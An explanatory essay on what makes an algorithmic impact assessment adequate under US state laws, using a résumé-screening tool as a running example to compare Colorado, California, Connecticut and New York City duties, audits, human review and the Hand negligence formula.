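# What counts as an adequate algorithmic impact assessment under US state law

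## What an algorithmic impact assessment is

An algorithmic impact assessment is a document in which an organisation describes an automated system, the harm it could foreseeably do, and the safeguards against that harm. These systems help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat or a course of treatment. Colorado law calls these "consequential decisions" and California law calls them "significant decisions". Other names for the document include risk assessment and data protection assessment. Moss, Metcalf and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, described the hope that an organisation can avoid some of a system's bad consequences, and soften others, by thinking them through in advance.

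New York City and several states have passed laws since 2021 requiring assessments of this general kind, and Colorado has repealed the first version of its law. The laws differ on who must do the assessment, what it must cover and whether anyone outside the organisation sees the result.

### One résumé screener, three documents

Suppose an employer advertises a customer-service job, receives 2,000 applications, and runs them through a résumé screener bought from a software vendor. The screener scores each résumé and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then interviews people from the top of the list.

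The vendor here is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the system. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect, anyone who deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination would also have been a developer. An employer that retrained the screener on its own past hires might well have qualified.

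The employer would write the impact assessment, or pay a consultant to write it. Going by the list in the Colorado act, it would cover:

- why the employer uses the screener, for which jobs, and with what benefit
- what goes in (résumés) and what comes out (a score and a rank)
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps the employer has taken against it
- any metrics the employer used to evaluate the screener's performance, and its known limitations
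- what applicants learn about the screener, and how the employer will monitor it in use

Most of this is description, and someone could write much of it without examining the software. The employer knows its own purposes and recruiters but probably knows very little about the vendor's training data, and the act limited the contents to what was "reasonably known by or available to the deployer". To narrow the gap in the employer's knowledge, the act required vendors to provide supporting documentation, such as model cards, which are short data sheets on a model's design and test results.

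A bias audit is much narrower, because it only compares outcomes between demographic groups. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent auditor who doesn't work for the employer or the vendor and has no financial stake in either. The city's rule gives an example very close to this case. A vendor collects past selection records from several employers and gives them to the auditor, who finds that 667 of 1,390 men moved forward (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.979. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, is 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, as the ranking screener does, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

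The audit in the city's example uses data from roughly 2,600 people who applied to other companies. The employer relying on it may have contributed no applicants. Even perfect ratios would not show whether high-scoring applicants are good at customer service.

That is a job for a wider technical audit, which tests the system or examines its records to establish facts about its behaviour. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes external auditors who examine datasets, models, technical documentation and system logs. For the screener, an auditor might compare scores with the later performance of the people hired, or submit the same résumé twice with a different name or file format to see whether the score changes. The auditor might also check the logs to learn which version of the software ranked which applicants. The vendor's own engineers, an outside firm or a university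 group could do this work and report their tests and findings. The employer could then cite those findings in its impact assessment, instead of relying on the vendor's brochure to support a claim such as "the screener identifies the best candidates".

### Treatment, impact, and two kinds of duty

Under discrimination law, the screener could discriminate in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when the screener subtracts points from applicants over fifty. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient legal justification. If the screener subtracts points for gaps in employment, for example, the rule doesn't mention sex, but it will probably deny interviews to more women than men, because more women leave work to look after children. Whether the rule is unlawful then depends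 partly on whether gaps are related to job performance. A low impact ratio is therefore a reason to ask for the justification, but it does not by itself establish a violation.

Colorado's 2024 act covered both kinds of discrimination, and so do California's employment rules, according to Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025).

The duties also differ in kind. Some require an organisation to follow a procedure. Under New York City's law, for example, an employer must have a bias audit no more than a year old and publish a summary of the results before using the screener. The ordinance sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a terrible ratio on time still complies. But candidates keep their right to sue, and a plaintiff may be able to use the published ratio as evidence.

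Other duties concern the result. California's employment rules, as summarised by the National Law Review, forbid employers to use automated systems that discriminate on protected grounds. If the screener discriminates, paperwork does not satisfy that duty. Colorado's 2024 act sat in between, with a duty of *reasonable care*, meaning the precautions a sensible organisation would take against foreseeable harm in the same circumstances.

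When a law imposes a procedural duty, the assessment may make up most of compliance, but when the duty concerns results, the assessment is only evidence and may count against its author.

### Where the idea came from

Algorithmic impact assessments follow an older procedural model, the environmental impact statement. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to set out the findings in such a statement. Its purpose was to inform officials and the public of the environmental harm a project would cause before work began. The statute does not require the agency to choose the least damaging option.

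Reisman, Schultz and colleagues applied this model to automated decisions by public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2018 report for the AI Now Institute. They wrote that environmental statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, but had earned credit for making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and for informing the public.

Reisman and colleagues propose a process that starts before an agency commits to a system. The agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system and discloses which systems it has or plans to acquire. It then assesses the likely effects on the people concerned and explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public can then comment, and anyone who thinks the agency has left out a system or missed a serious problem can challenge it before an oversight body and, if that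 fails, in court. The agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two years. The proposal has four aims: public knowledge of which systems affect people's lives, more expertise inside agencies, continuing review by outside researchers, and a real chance for the public to dispute a system's use.

One of their cases shows why they emphasized timing and disclosure. The data-analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. An assessment that covered every system, however the agency acquired it, would have started the debate over the platform before the police deployed it.

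All of this concerned government. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that much of the danger to civil rights lay with private companies, whose trade secrets shield their algorithms from scrutiny, and that legislators seemed reluctant to act. Her remedies included impact statements by the companies, codes of conduct and whistleblower protection. The résumé screener belongs to this private setting. A private employer has no public comment period and usually no duty to open its files to researchers, so much of what Reisman and colleagues relied on to keep agencies honest is missing.

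Canada's federal government instead uses a scored questionnaire, which departments must complete for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage determines which of four impact levels the project falls under. Each level sets the safeguards the department must apply, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement.

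For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III (high impact). With the deduction, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II (moderate impact).

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the final version. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in its employment insurance programme shows the points beside an answer and the department's reason for wanting the model, which was to reduce a backlog of recalculations. The questionnaire is used to sort projects by risk and match safeguards to that risk. It gives officials a consistent method and lets outsiders read the results, but it gives outsiders far less say than the 2018 proposal would have.

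A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for what it doesn't know, but it has the wrong effect on the risk questions, where a system looks safer the less the department knows about it. The secretariat's own team calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

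### How the state laws developed

The American laws borrowed pieces of this history and did not settle on one design.

- **2021.** New York City's council passed its bias-audit law in November, with effect from 1 January 2023. It covers hiring and promotion within the city.
- **2024.** Colorado enacted what Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls the first comprehensive state statute on AI. It required impact assessments from deployers. The legislature later moved the start from February to 30 June 2026.
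- **2025.** California finished two separate sets of rules. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced the employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025. The state's privacy regulator adopted the other set in July, and these require risk assessments from certain businesses. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but their duties on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) begin a year later.
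- **2026.** A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's 2024 act on 27 April, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reported. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists technical documentation, notices to consumers, human review and record-keeping. It does not list an impact assessment.

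Colorado's new duties and California's ADMT duties both start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft at the state's hearing on 26 October.

A separate group of laws places duties on companies that develop *frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models above a computing threshold set by statute. These laws include California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois act requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. An employer that uses a résumé screener would not normally have duties under these laws, even if the screener uses a frontier model to score applicants.

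### Four questions for judging an assessment

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessments in many fields, identifies ten components that they all share, including the event that triggers an assessment, the method, the assessors and the redress for harm. That list is useful for designing a system of assessments, but four questions are more practical for reviewing a single finished one.

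1. Does the document meet the legal text? This means checking the author, the date and the contents against the statute that applies, and the answer can change at a border. Colorado's 2024 act called for "any metrics used" to evaluate the system. Read literally, an employer that had used none had none to report. In New York City the same employer would need selection or scoring rates for every group that the rule covers.

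2. Does its evidence support its claims? If the employer writes that the screener "does not discriminate" and cites the vendor's pooled figures, the evidence concerns other companies' applicants and the claim concerns its own. The measurements may also miss the harm. *Assembling Accountability* describes cases in which the impacts that assessors measured did not capture what happened to people on the ground. New York City's required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so a screener that buries older or disabled applicants could produce a spotless table.

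3. Can an outsider check it? A regulator, a researcher or a rejected applicant would need the document itself and enough of the underlying data or access to repeat the important tests. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. The internal work may be excellent. Nobody outside can tell.

4. Does it change what the organisation does? Reisman and colleagues worried that an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". With the screener, change might mean that the employer drops the penalty for employment gaps, has recruiters read a sample of low-ranked résumés, or declines to buy the product. Sometimes the system is fine and nothing needs to change, so the absence of changes proves little. A better test is whether a bad finding would have had consequences: whether the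 employer decided beforehand what result would stop the launch, and gave somebody the authority to stop it.

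## Finding which state duty applies

An employer that uses the résumé screener may owe a written assessment in one state, a letter to every rejected applicant in another, and nothing in a third. The duty depends on where the applicants live or hope to work, what kind of decision the employer is making, how much of that decision the software makes, and whether an exemption applies. The software's share of the decision causes most of the difficulty, because California and Colorado set very different thresholds for it.

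### People, employers and decisions

California's duties come from a privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which protects state residents and applies only to businesses that meet any one of three thresholds. Zweifel-Keegan gives these as about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set out the detailed duties. Government bodies and many non-profits do not have to follow them.

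The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the repealed 2024 act, has no size threshold and applies to non-profits. It covers job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone seeking an opportunity in Colorado from a person or company that does business there. So an applicant in Kansas who wants a job in Denver is probably a "consumer" under the act.

Both states' lists of decisions cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs and health care. Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. Within employment, California includes independent contracting and the allocation of work, whereas Colorado's act requires at least a possible employer–employee relationship. A delivery platform that ranks freelance couriers could therefore have duties in California but none in Colorado. Colorado goes further on price. A landlord who offers an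 apartment at a much larger deposit has made a consequential decision there if the deposit is likely to keep the tenant out. California's definition depends on whether the landlord provided or denied the housing.

Neither state's law targets calculators, spam filters or ordinary spreadsheets. Colorado also exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review. General chatbots are exempt if nobody configured or intended them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. If a recruiter pastes fifty résumés into such a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the chatbot's developer can rely on those terms, but the employer probably can't because its recruiter intended the forbidden use.

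Some of Colorado's exemptions depend on the sector, and they tend not to cover employment decisions. Because federal health-privacy law already applies to hospitals, a Colorado hospital is largely exempt when it treats patients, but it has the ordinary duties when it screens nurses' résumés. Insurers already subject to Colorado's statute on insurance algorithms are in a similar position. A lender that sends the notice required by federal credit law doesn't need to send another if that notice also contains what Colorado requires.

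### How much the software decides

In California, ADMT is technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so a manager who approves a list without reading anything doesn't qualify.

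Colorado's definition of ADMT covers any output that helps to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The duties apply when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The act lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect the outcome. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, called this threshold significantly lower than California's and asked the attorney general to tighten it by rule.

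If the recruiter reads all 2,000 résumés, sees the screener's score beside each one, and can ignore it, that is human involvement, so the screener is not ADMT in California. It may well be covered in Colorado, because a score that moved some applicants up the pile affected the outcome.

Suppose the recruiter opens only the top 100. Colorado's law clearly covers this, but it is less certain that California's does. A human reviewed the 100, but nobody looked at more than the rank of the other 1,900, so the more natural reading is that the software alone rejected them. The California regulation's example doesn't help much, because it involves an employer that lets emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire with no human involvement.

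The same product can be ADMT in one office but not in another, depending on how people use it. A technical audit could help establish how it is used, since access logs would show whether anyone opened the low-ranked résumés. California's test does not consider how often the reviewer disagrees with the software, so a trained reviewer with full authority who reads every file still counts as human involvement, even if they agree with the ranking every time.

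Colorado's attorney general has tried to define material influence by rule. The first draft, dated 11 August 2026, offered two standards and invited the public to choose between them. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both versions presumed material influence when an output ranked or scored a person, the decision-maker either reviewed the output or saw only what it had let through, and the outcome was consistent with the output. An employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. The résumé screener closely matches the conditions for the presumption.

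An interim draft of 6 October chose one of the standards and kept a presumption that is triggered when a human reviewer agrees with the software. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argues that a trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software will trigger it, and that a more accurate tool will trigger it more often. Crenshaw would drop agreement as a trigger and look at the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence instead.

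The objection has some merit, since two competent readers of the same résumé often agree. But agreement only triggers the presumption, and the draft lets an employer rebut it by showing an independent review of substantial information, hard cut-offs that it applied consistently, or other evidence from the time. The employer has that evidence and the applicant doesn't, which is a decent reason to make the employer produce it. The objection also does little to defend a recruiter who never opened the other 1,900 résumés.

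### California's risk assessment

A business must do a risk assessment before it begins any of six kinds of processing, one of which is using ADMT for a significant decision. Some of the others can apply even to an employer whose recruiters read every application. Processing sensitive personal information, such as ethnicity or health data, requires an assessment unless a narrow exception for things like payroll and benefits applies. An application form with a question about ethnicity may therefore trigger the requirement. Using software that monitors applicants in video interviews to infer their ability or reliability may also trigger it. A vendor that trains a hiring tool on people's data may have to do its own assessment.

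The business must record the following in a *risk assessment report*:

- its purpose, in specific terms ("to improve our services" is too vague)
- the categories of personal information, and the minimum it needs
- how the processing works, including sources, retention, the rough number of people and the outside companies that receive data
- for ADMT, the system's logic, the assumptions and limitations of that logic, the output, and how the business will use the output to decide
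- the safeguards it plans
- whether it will go ahead
- who supplied the information, who approved the assessment and when

Someone with the authority to help decide whether to go ahead with the processing must review and approve the assessment. Employees whose work involves the processing must contribute to it. The business may also include outside experts, consumer groups and the people affected, but it doesn't have to.

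This list omits harms and benefits, although the regulation requires the business to identify the negative effects on consumers' privacy, with their sources and causes, and the benefits to everyone concerned. For these two items the text uses only "identify", while every other item has "identify and document in a risk assessment report". The definition of the report confirms the difference, because it refers to the other seven numbered requirements and omits these two. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) describes a report with nine categories of information, which may be sound advice but is more than the regulation requires.

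This seems deliberate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, which explains the changes the agency made after public comment, says the new wording clarifies which portions the business must document in the report. The agency also deleted a duty to identify how each safeguard addresses the harms. A regulator who demands the résumé screener's report could therefore receive a line about quarterly training for recruiters and no mention of age discrimination, the problem the training was meant to address.

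A careful employer will record negative impacts anyway. It must update the assessment when a change creates a new one or worsens an existing one, and it would struggle to identify such a change without a record of the earlier impacts.

The assessment is supposed to determine whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to the consumer, the business, other stakeholders and the public. "Privacy" is broad here, as the regulation's examples of harm include unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities, lower pay based on profiling, and distress. The regulation provides no scale for comparing harms with benefits, so an employer must decide how to weigh wrongly rejected applicants against recruiters' time saved, even though it is one of the beneficiaries.

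Under the regulation, the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. But the article on risk assessments does not expressly forbid a business from going ahead after an unfavourable result, although the report must state whether the business will do so.

An earlier draft would have required a business using ADMT to identify certain evaluations of the system, along with its policies, procedures and training. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted that requirement, according to the same statement. It also removed requirements on the quality of the personal information and language on evaluating the need for human involvement. Policies, procedures and training now appear only among the optional safeguards, which a business *may* consider to make sure that its ADMT works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

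So an employer can complete the assessment without testing the screener or disclosing that it ran no test. The closest thing to a technical question is about the logic and its limitations, and an employer can answer that from the vendor's manual.

Testing matters more under a neighbouring part of the same regulations. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses ADMT for significant decisions must give people notice beforehand, explain on request how the system processed their information, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, in hiring, an employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Whether the tool works is a question of fact, so an employer with no evidence may be unable to defend its use of this exception if someone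 checks.

Under California's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a business must complete its assessment before the processing begins. If the processing was already under way when the regulations took effect, the deadline is 31 December 2027. The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose or many complaints about privacy risks. It must keep the assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. It can reuse an assessment it wrote for another state if it adds anything else California requires.

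The first filing, for 2026 and 2027 together, is due on 1 April 2028. It contains very little:

- the business's name and a contact
- the period, and the number of assessments for each kind of processing
- which categories of personal information they involved
- a statement by a responsible executive, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments and that the filing is true

The agency would learn from this that the employer had done, say, four assessments, but nothing about the screener. To find out about the screener, the agency or the state attorney general has to request the report, which the business must hand over within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) also distinguishes information about assessments, which businesses submit regularly, from completed reports, which they disclose on demand. The regulation doesn't require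 businesses to publish either.

### Colorado's notices and human review

The 2026 Colorado act does not require an impact assessment. It also drops mandatory risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes. Instead, it gives individuals rights, most of which apply after something has gone wrong for them.

The employer must tell applicants about the screener before using it, and a prominent notice near the application form is enough. If the screener materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the screener's role in it. The employer must also explain how to get more information, including the screener's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data. The applicant can then ask to correct factual errors in the data, but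 not the score itself.

Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer's explanation could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies". In one example, an applicant is rejected because of what the software inferred about their socioeconomic status from employment history and location. The employer would have to name the inference and the data behind it. If the main reason was a score, the employer would have to disclose the score. The attorney general has since revised and renumbered these rules, so the details may change again.

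A rejected applicant can also request "meaningful human review", to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for the résumé-screening tool means reading the résumé, and must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations and the principal factors behind it.

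In California, an employer can therefore avoid the ADMT rules altogether by involving a human before the decision, while Colorado offers human review afterwards as a remedy. This review can help an individual applicant but is poorly suited to finding patterns, because each reviewer sees only one file. A penalty for employment gaps that denies hundreds of women an interview may look defensible in each file.

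For three years after each decision, the employer must keep records that demonstrate its compliance. These may include version identifiers, change logs and documentation of important fixes, but need not include test results. The version history would help a later auditor.

The act leaves Colorado's discrimination law in place and adds that, when an applicant sues for unlawful discrimination, the court divides liability between the vendor and the employer according to their relative fault. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. A vendor that sold a screener for ranking job applicants is probably not liable if the employer used it to choose whom to dismiss. The act voids contract terms that indemnify either party for its own discrimination, but both can still buy insurance.

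Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, review and record-keeping duties. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. That requirement expires in 2030. Compliance with the act is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

Business groups think the draft rules go too far. Crenshaw objects that employers would have to name each source of data, down to individual data brokers, when the act requires only "types, categories, and sources". But if categories were enough, the word "sources" would add nothing. Crenshaw also objects to giving applicants their final score or rank, because people could use it to work out how a proprietary model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little, but several hundred applicants who pooled their scores might learn something, and so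 might a researcher looking for bias.

The Chamber's position on human review is weaker. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, and does not default to the output. Crenshaw writes that it requires only the training and the authority, and that the draft rule is too prescriptive by comparison.

The complaint about time is stronger. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, but the draft came out on 6 October, less than three months before the act takes effect. The attorney general has said enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this statement is not binding. The Chamber wants twelve months from the final rules. Law360's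 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups made similar requests at the October hearing and complained about conflicts with existing law.

Consumer advocates think the rules do too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments that called the rules a positive step but pointed to provisions deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Neither camp's objections would restore a duty to assess the system before using it. The legislature removed that duty, and it would be hard for the attorney general to restore it under a power to clarify notices and review.

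### Profiling assessments under privacy laws

Colorado still requires some assessments under a different statute, the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021. The 2026 act did not change that statute. It rewrote only the part of Colorado's consumer-protection law that dealt with automated decisions. The Privacy Act requires a *data protection assessment* for profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, when the profiling poses a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or physical injury, or other substantial harm.

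The rules under the privacy act are more technical than anything in California's regulations. The assessment must explain the training data and logic of the profiling system. If the company bought the software, the assessment must include copies of relevant evaluations of the software's accuracy and reliability. It must also describe how the company evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, and give the results. When the profiling feeds into decisions about matters such as housing, loans or health care, the company must update the assessment every year with a new fairness evaluation. The rules don't specify a method, a sample size or a pass mark, so a weak evaluation might satisfy them, but a company that had done no evaluation would have an incomplete assessment.

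None of this applies to the résumé screener, because the privacy act's definition of a consumer excludes job applicants and employees. The 2026 act lifts that exclusion only for the right to correct data.

Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025 to add an impact assessment for profiling that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. The requirement applies to processing from August 2026. The assessment's contents resemble those in Colorado's repealed 2024 act, including the weak rule that companies report any metrics they used. Connecticut's act also excludes people in an employment context. The attorneys general of both states can demand the assessments, but neither state requires companies to publish them.

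### Public agencies

California's privacy regulations don't bind government. Colorado's 2026 act covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado". It's debatable whether that includes a county benefits office, though it more clearly includes a private contractor that runs eligibility checks for the county.

New York's LOADinG Act of December 2024 originally required state agencies to assess automated decision systems regularly and to test them for accuracy and bias. The legislature amended it within two months, and the remaining duties appear to be mostly disclosure. Agencies publish lists of the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems.

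A 2023 Connecticut statute bars a state agency from deploying an AI system until it has done an impact assessment to ensure that the system will not cause unlawful discrimination. This is closer to what Reisman and colleagues proposed in 2018, but it lacks their public challenge process.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could override most of these state duties. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It works through lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and pressure on Congress, because an executive order cannot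 itself repeal a state statute.

Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026) that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new Colorado act. Davis Polk says the start date also depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although the act itself sets 1 January 2027 without that condition. As of 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date, and an employer should plan on it.

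### The duties side by side

The table includes New York City's bias-audit law for comparison. The California penalties are the 2025 amounts, which the state adjusts for inflation.

| Law | Trigger | Required contents | Is a test mandatory? | Who sees the result | When to update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | ADMT makes a significant decision without human involvement, or another listed use of personal data | Purpose, data, logic, output, safeguards, decision to proceed; harms and benefits may stay out of the report | No | The agency gets counts and an attestation; the agency or attorney general gets the report on request | Every three years; within 45 days of a material change | Up to $2,663 per violation, $7,988 if intentional |
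| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output materially influences a consequential decision | No assessment; notice, explanation, human review, records | No | The affected person gets the notice and explanation | No periodic review; keep records three years | Up to $20,000 per violation, usually after a chance to cure |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Risky profiling, outside employment | Training data, logic, human involvement, fairness evaluation, safeguards | In effect yes, for significant decisions; no set method | Attorney general, on request | Yearly for significant decisions | Up to $20,000 per violation |
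| Connecticut privacy act | Profiling for a significant decision, outside employment | Purpose, risks, inputs and outputs, any metrics used, monitoring | No | Attorney general, on request | No fixed interval | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An automated tool substantially assists hiring or promotion | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Yes | The public, in a summary | Yearly | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

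Suppose the employer has $60 million in revenue and recruits nationally. Of its 2,000 applicants, 300 live in California and 150 live in Colorado or want to work there. The recruiter reads only the top 100 résumés.

For the Californian applicants, the employer should assume that the screener is ADMT. If it started using the software in 2024, it has until the end of 2027 to finish the risk assessment. If it started in March 2026, the assessment was due before the software screened any résumés. The employer can avoid the assessment by having a trained recruiter read all 300 Californian résumés and make the final decisions. At two minutes each, that would take ten hours, quite possibly less than the assessment. The applicants might be better off too, but the employer would have even less reason to find out whether the ranking is any good.

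For the Colorado group, the employer must post a notice from 1 January 2027, send an explanation to everyone the screener helped to reject, and be ready to review files by hand. Nobody has to examine the screener as a whole. If some of the jobs are in New York City, the employer also needs a yearly bias audit, the only one of these duties that requires any calculation. A large Colorado landlord that ranked prospective tenants with similar software would need a fairness evaluation every year.

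## What reasonable care requires and what an assessment can prove

An employer can follow every required procedure and still be careless. Under negligence law, reasonable care depends on what the employer knew and what it should have found out. It doesn't require precautions that look obvious only in hindsight. Colorado has dropped this standard for automated decisions, but anyone judging an assessment still has to decide how much testing was enough.

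### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who looked after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

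B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Suppose a thorough test of the résumé screener costs $60,000. The employer thinks there is a 5% chance that the screener will wrongly reject enough people to cause $2 million in losses, mostly wages they would have earned. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, which is more than the cost of the test, so the employer should pay for it. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss would equal the cost of the test.

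This calculation assumes that the test would prevent the whole loss, but a test only finds a problem, which someone then has to fix. If the test would catch the fault half the time, it would prevent an expected loss of $50,000 and would no longer be worth $60,000. The loss should also include the harm to applicants, and an employer that counts only its own likely fines and legal bills will greatly underestimate it.

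The bigger difficulty is justifying the 5% estimate. Fire insurers have decades of claims to work from, but nobody has a comparable record for this version of the screener and this employer's applicants. An employer that guesses 1% gets an expected loss of $20,000 and doesn't test, while one that guesses 5% does test. Neither can show that the other is wrong without the test results. An employer that would rather not know the actual probability can therefore choose 1% to justify not testing.

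The employer could first compare past interview rates for men and women. This might cost $3,000, which is worth paying if the chance of the $2 million loss is above 0.15%, again assuming that the check would prevent the loss. If the rates look odd, the employer has a reason to raise its estimate of that chance and pay for the full test. The vendor could also run the $60,000 test once and spread the cost over 100 customers at $600 each, although the results might not hold for a particular customer's applicants.

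An employer that doesn't test its screener may fall short of reasonable care even if its competitors don't test theirs either, although their practice is relevant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry them.

Courts rarely put figures into the formula, and juries usually hear only about the reasonable person. But the formula still suggests that an assessment should include the tests the employer considered, what each would have cost, the employer's estimate of the harm, and the basis for that estimate. If the employer wrote down a guess of 1%, a court can ask where it came from.

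### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 would have required an employer using the screener to take reasonable care to protect people from "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Including foreseeable risks partly addressed the problem of employers choosing not to know, because ignorance was no excuse if a sensible employer would have seen the risk.

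*Algorithmic discrimination* meant unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic. The many protected characteristics included age, disability, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. Foreseeable risks would have included penalties for gaps in employment, which could disadvantage women, and penalties for clumsy phrasing, which could disadvantage people who learned English late.

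The act required an impact assessment for a system in use at least once a year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to contain at least the items listed earlier for the screener. An employer that had customised the screener also had to describe the categories of data it used to do so. After a substantial modification, the employer had to state how far its use had departed from the uses the vendor intended. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an employer could reuse an assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar to the one this act required.

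A separate clause came closer to requiring a test, because it made the employer review each system every year "to ensure" that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination. It's hard to see how an employer could do that for a résumé screener without looking at who got interviews. But the act named no method, and it didn't expressly require a report of the review.

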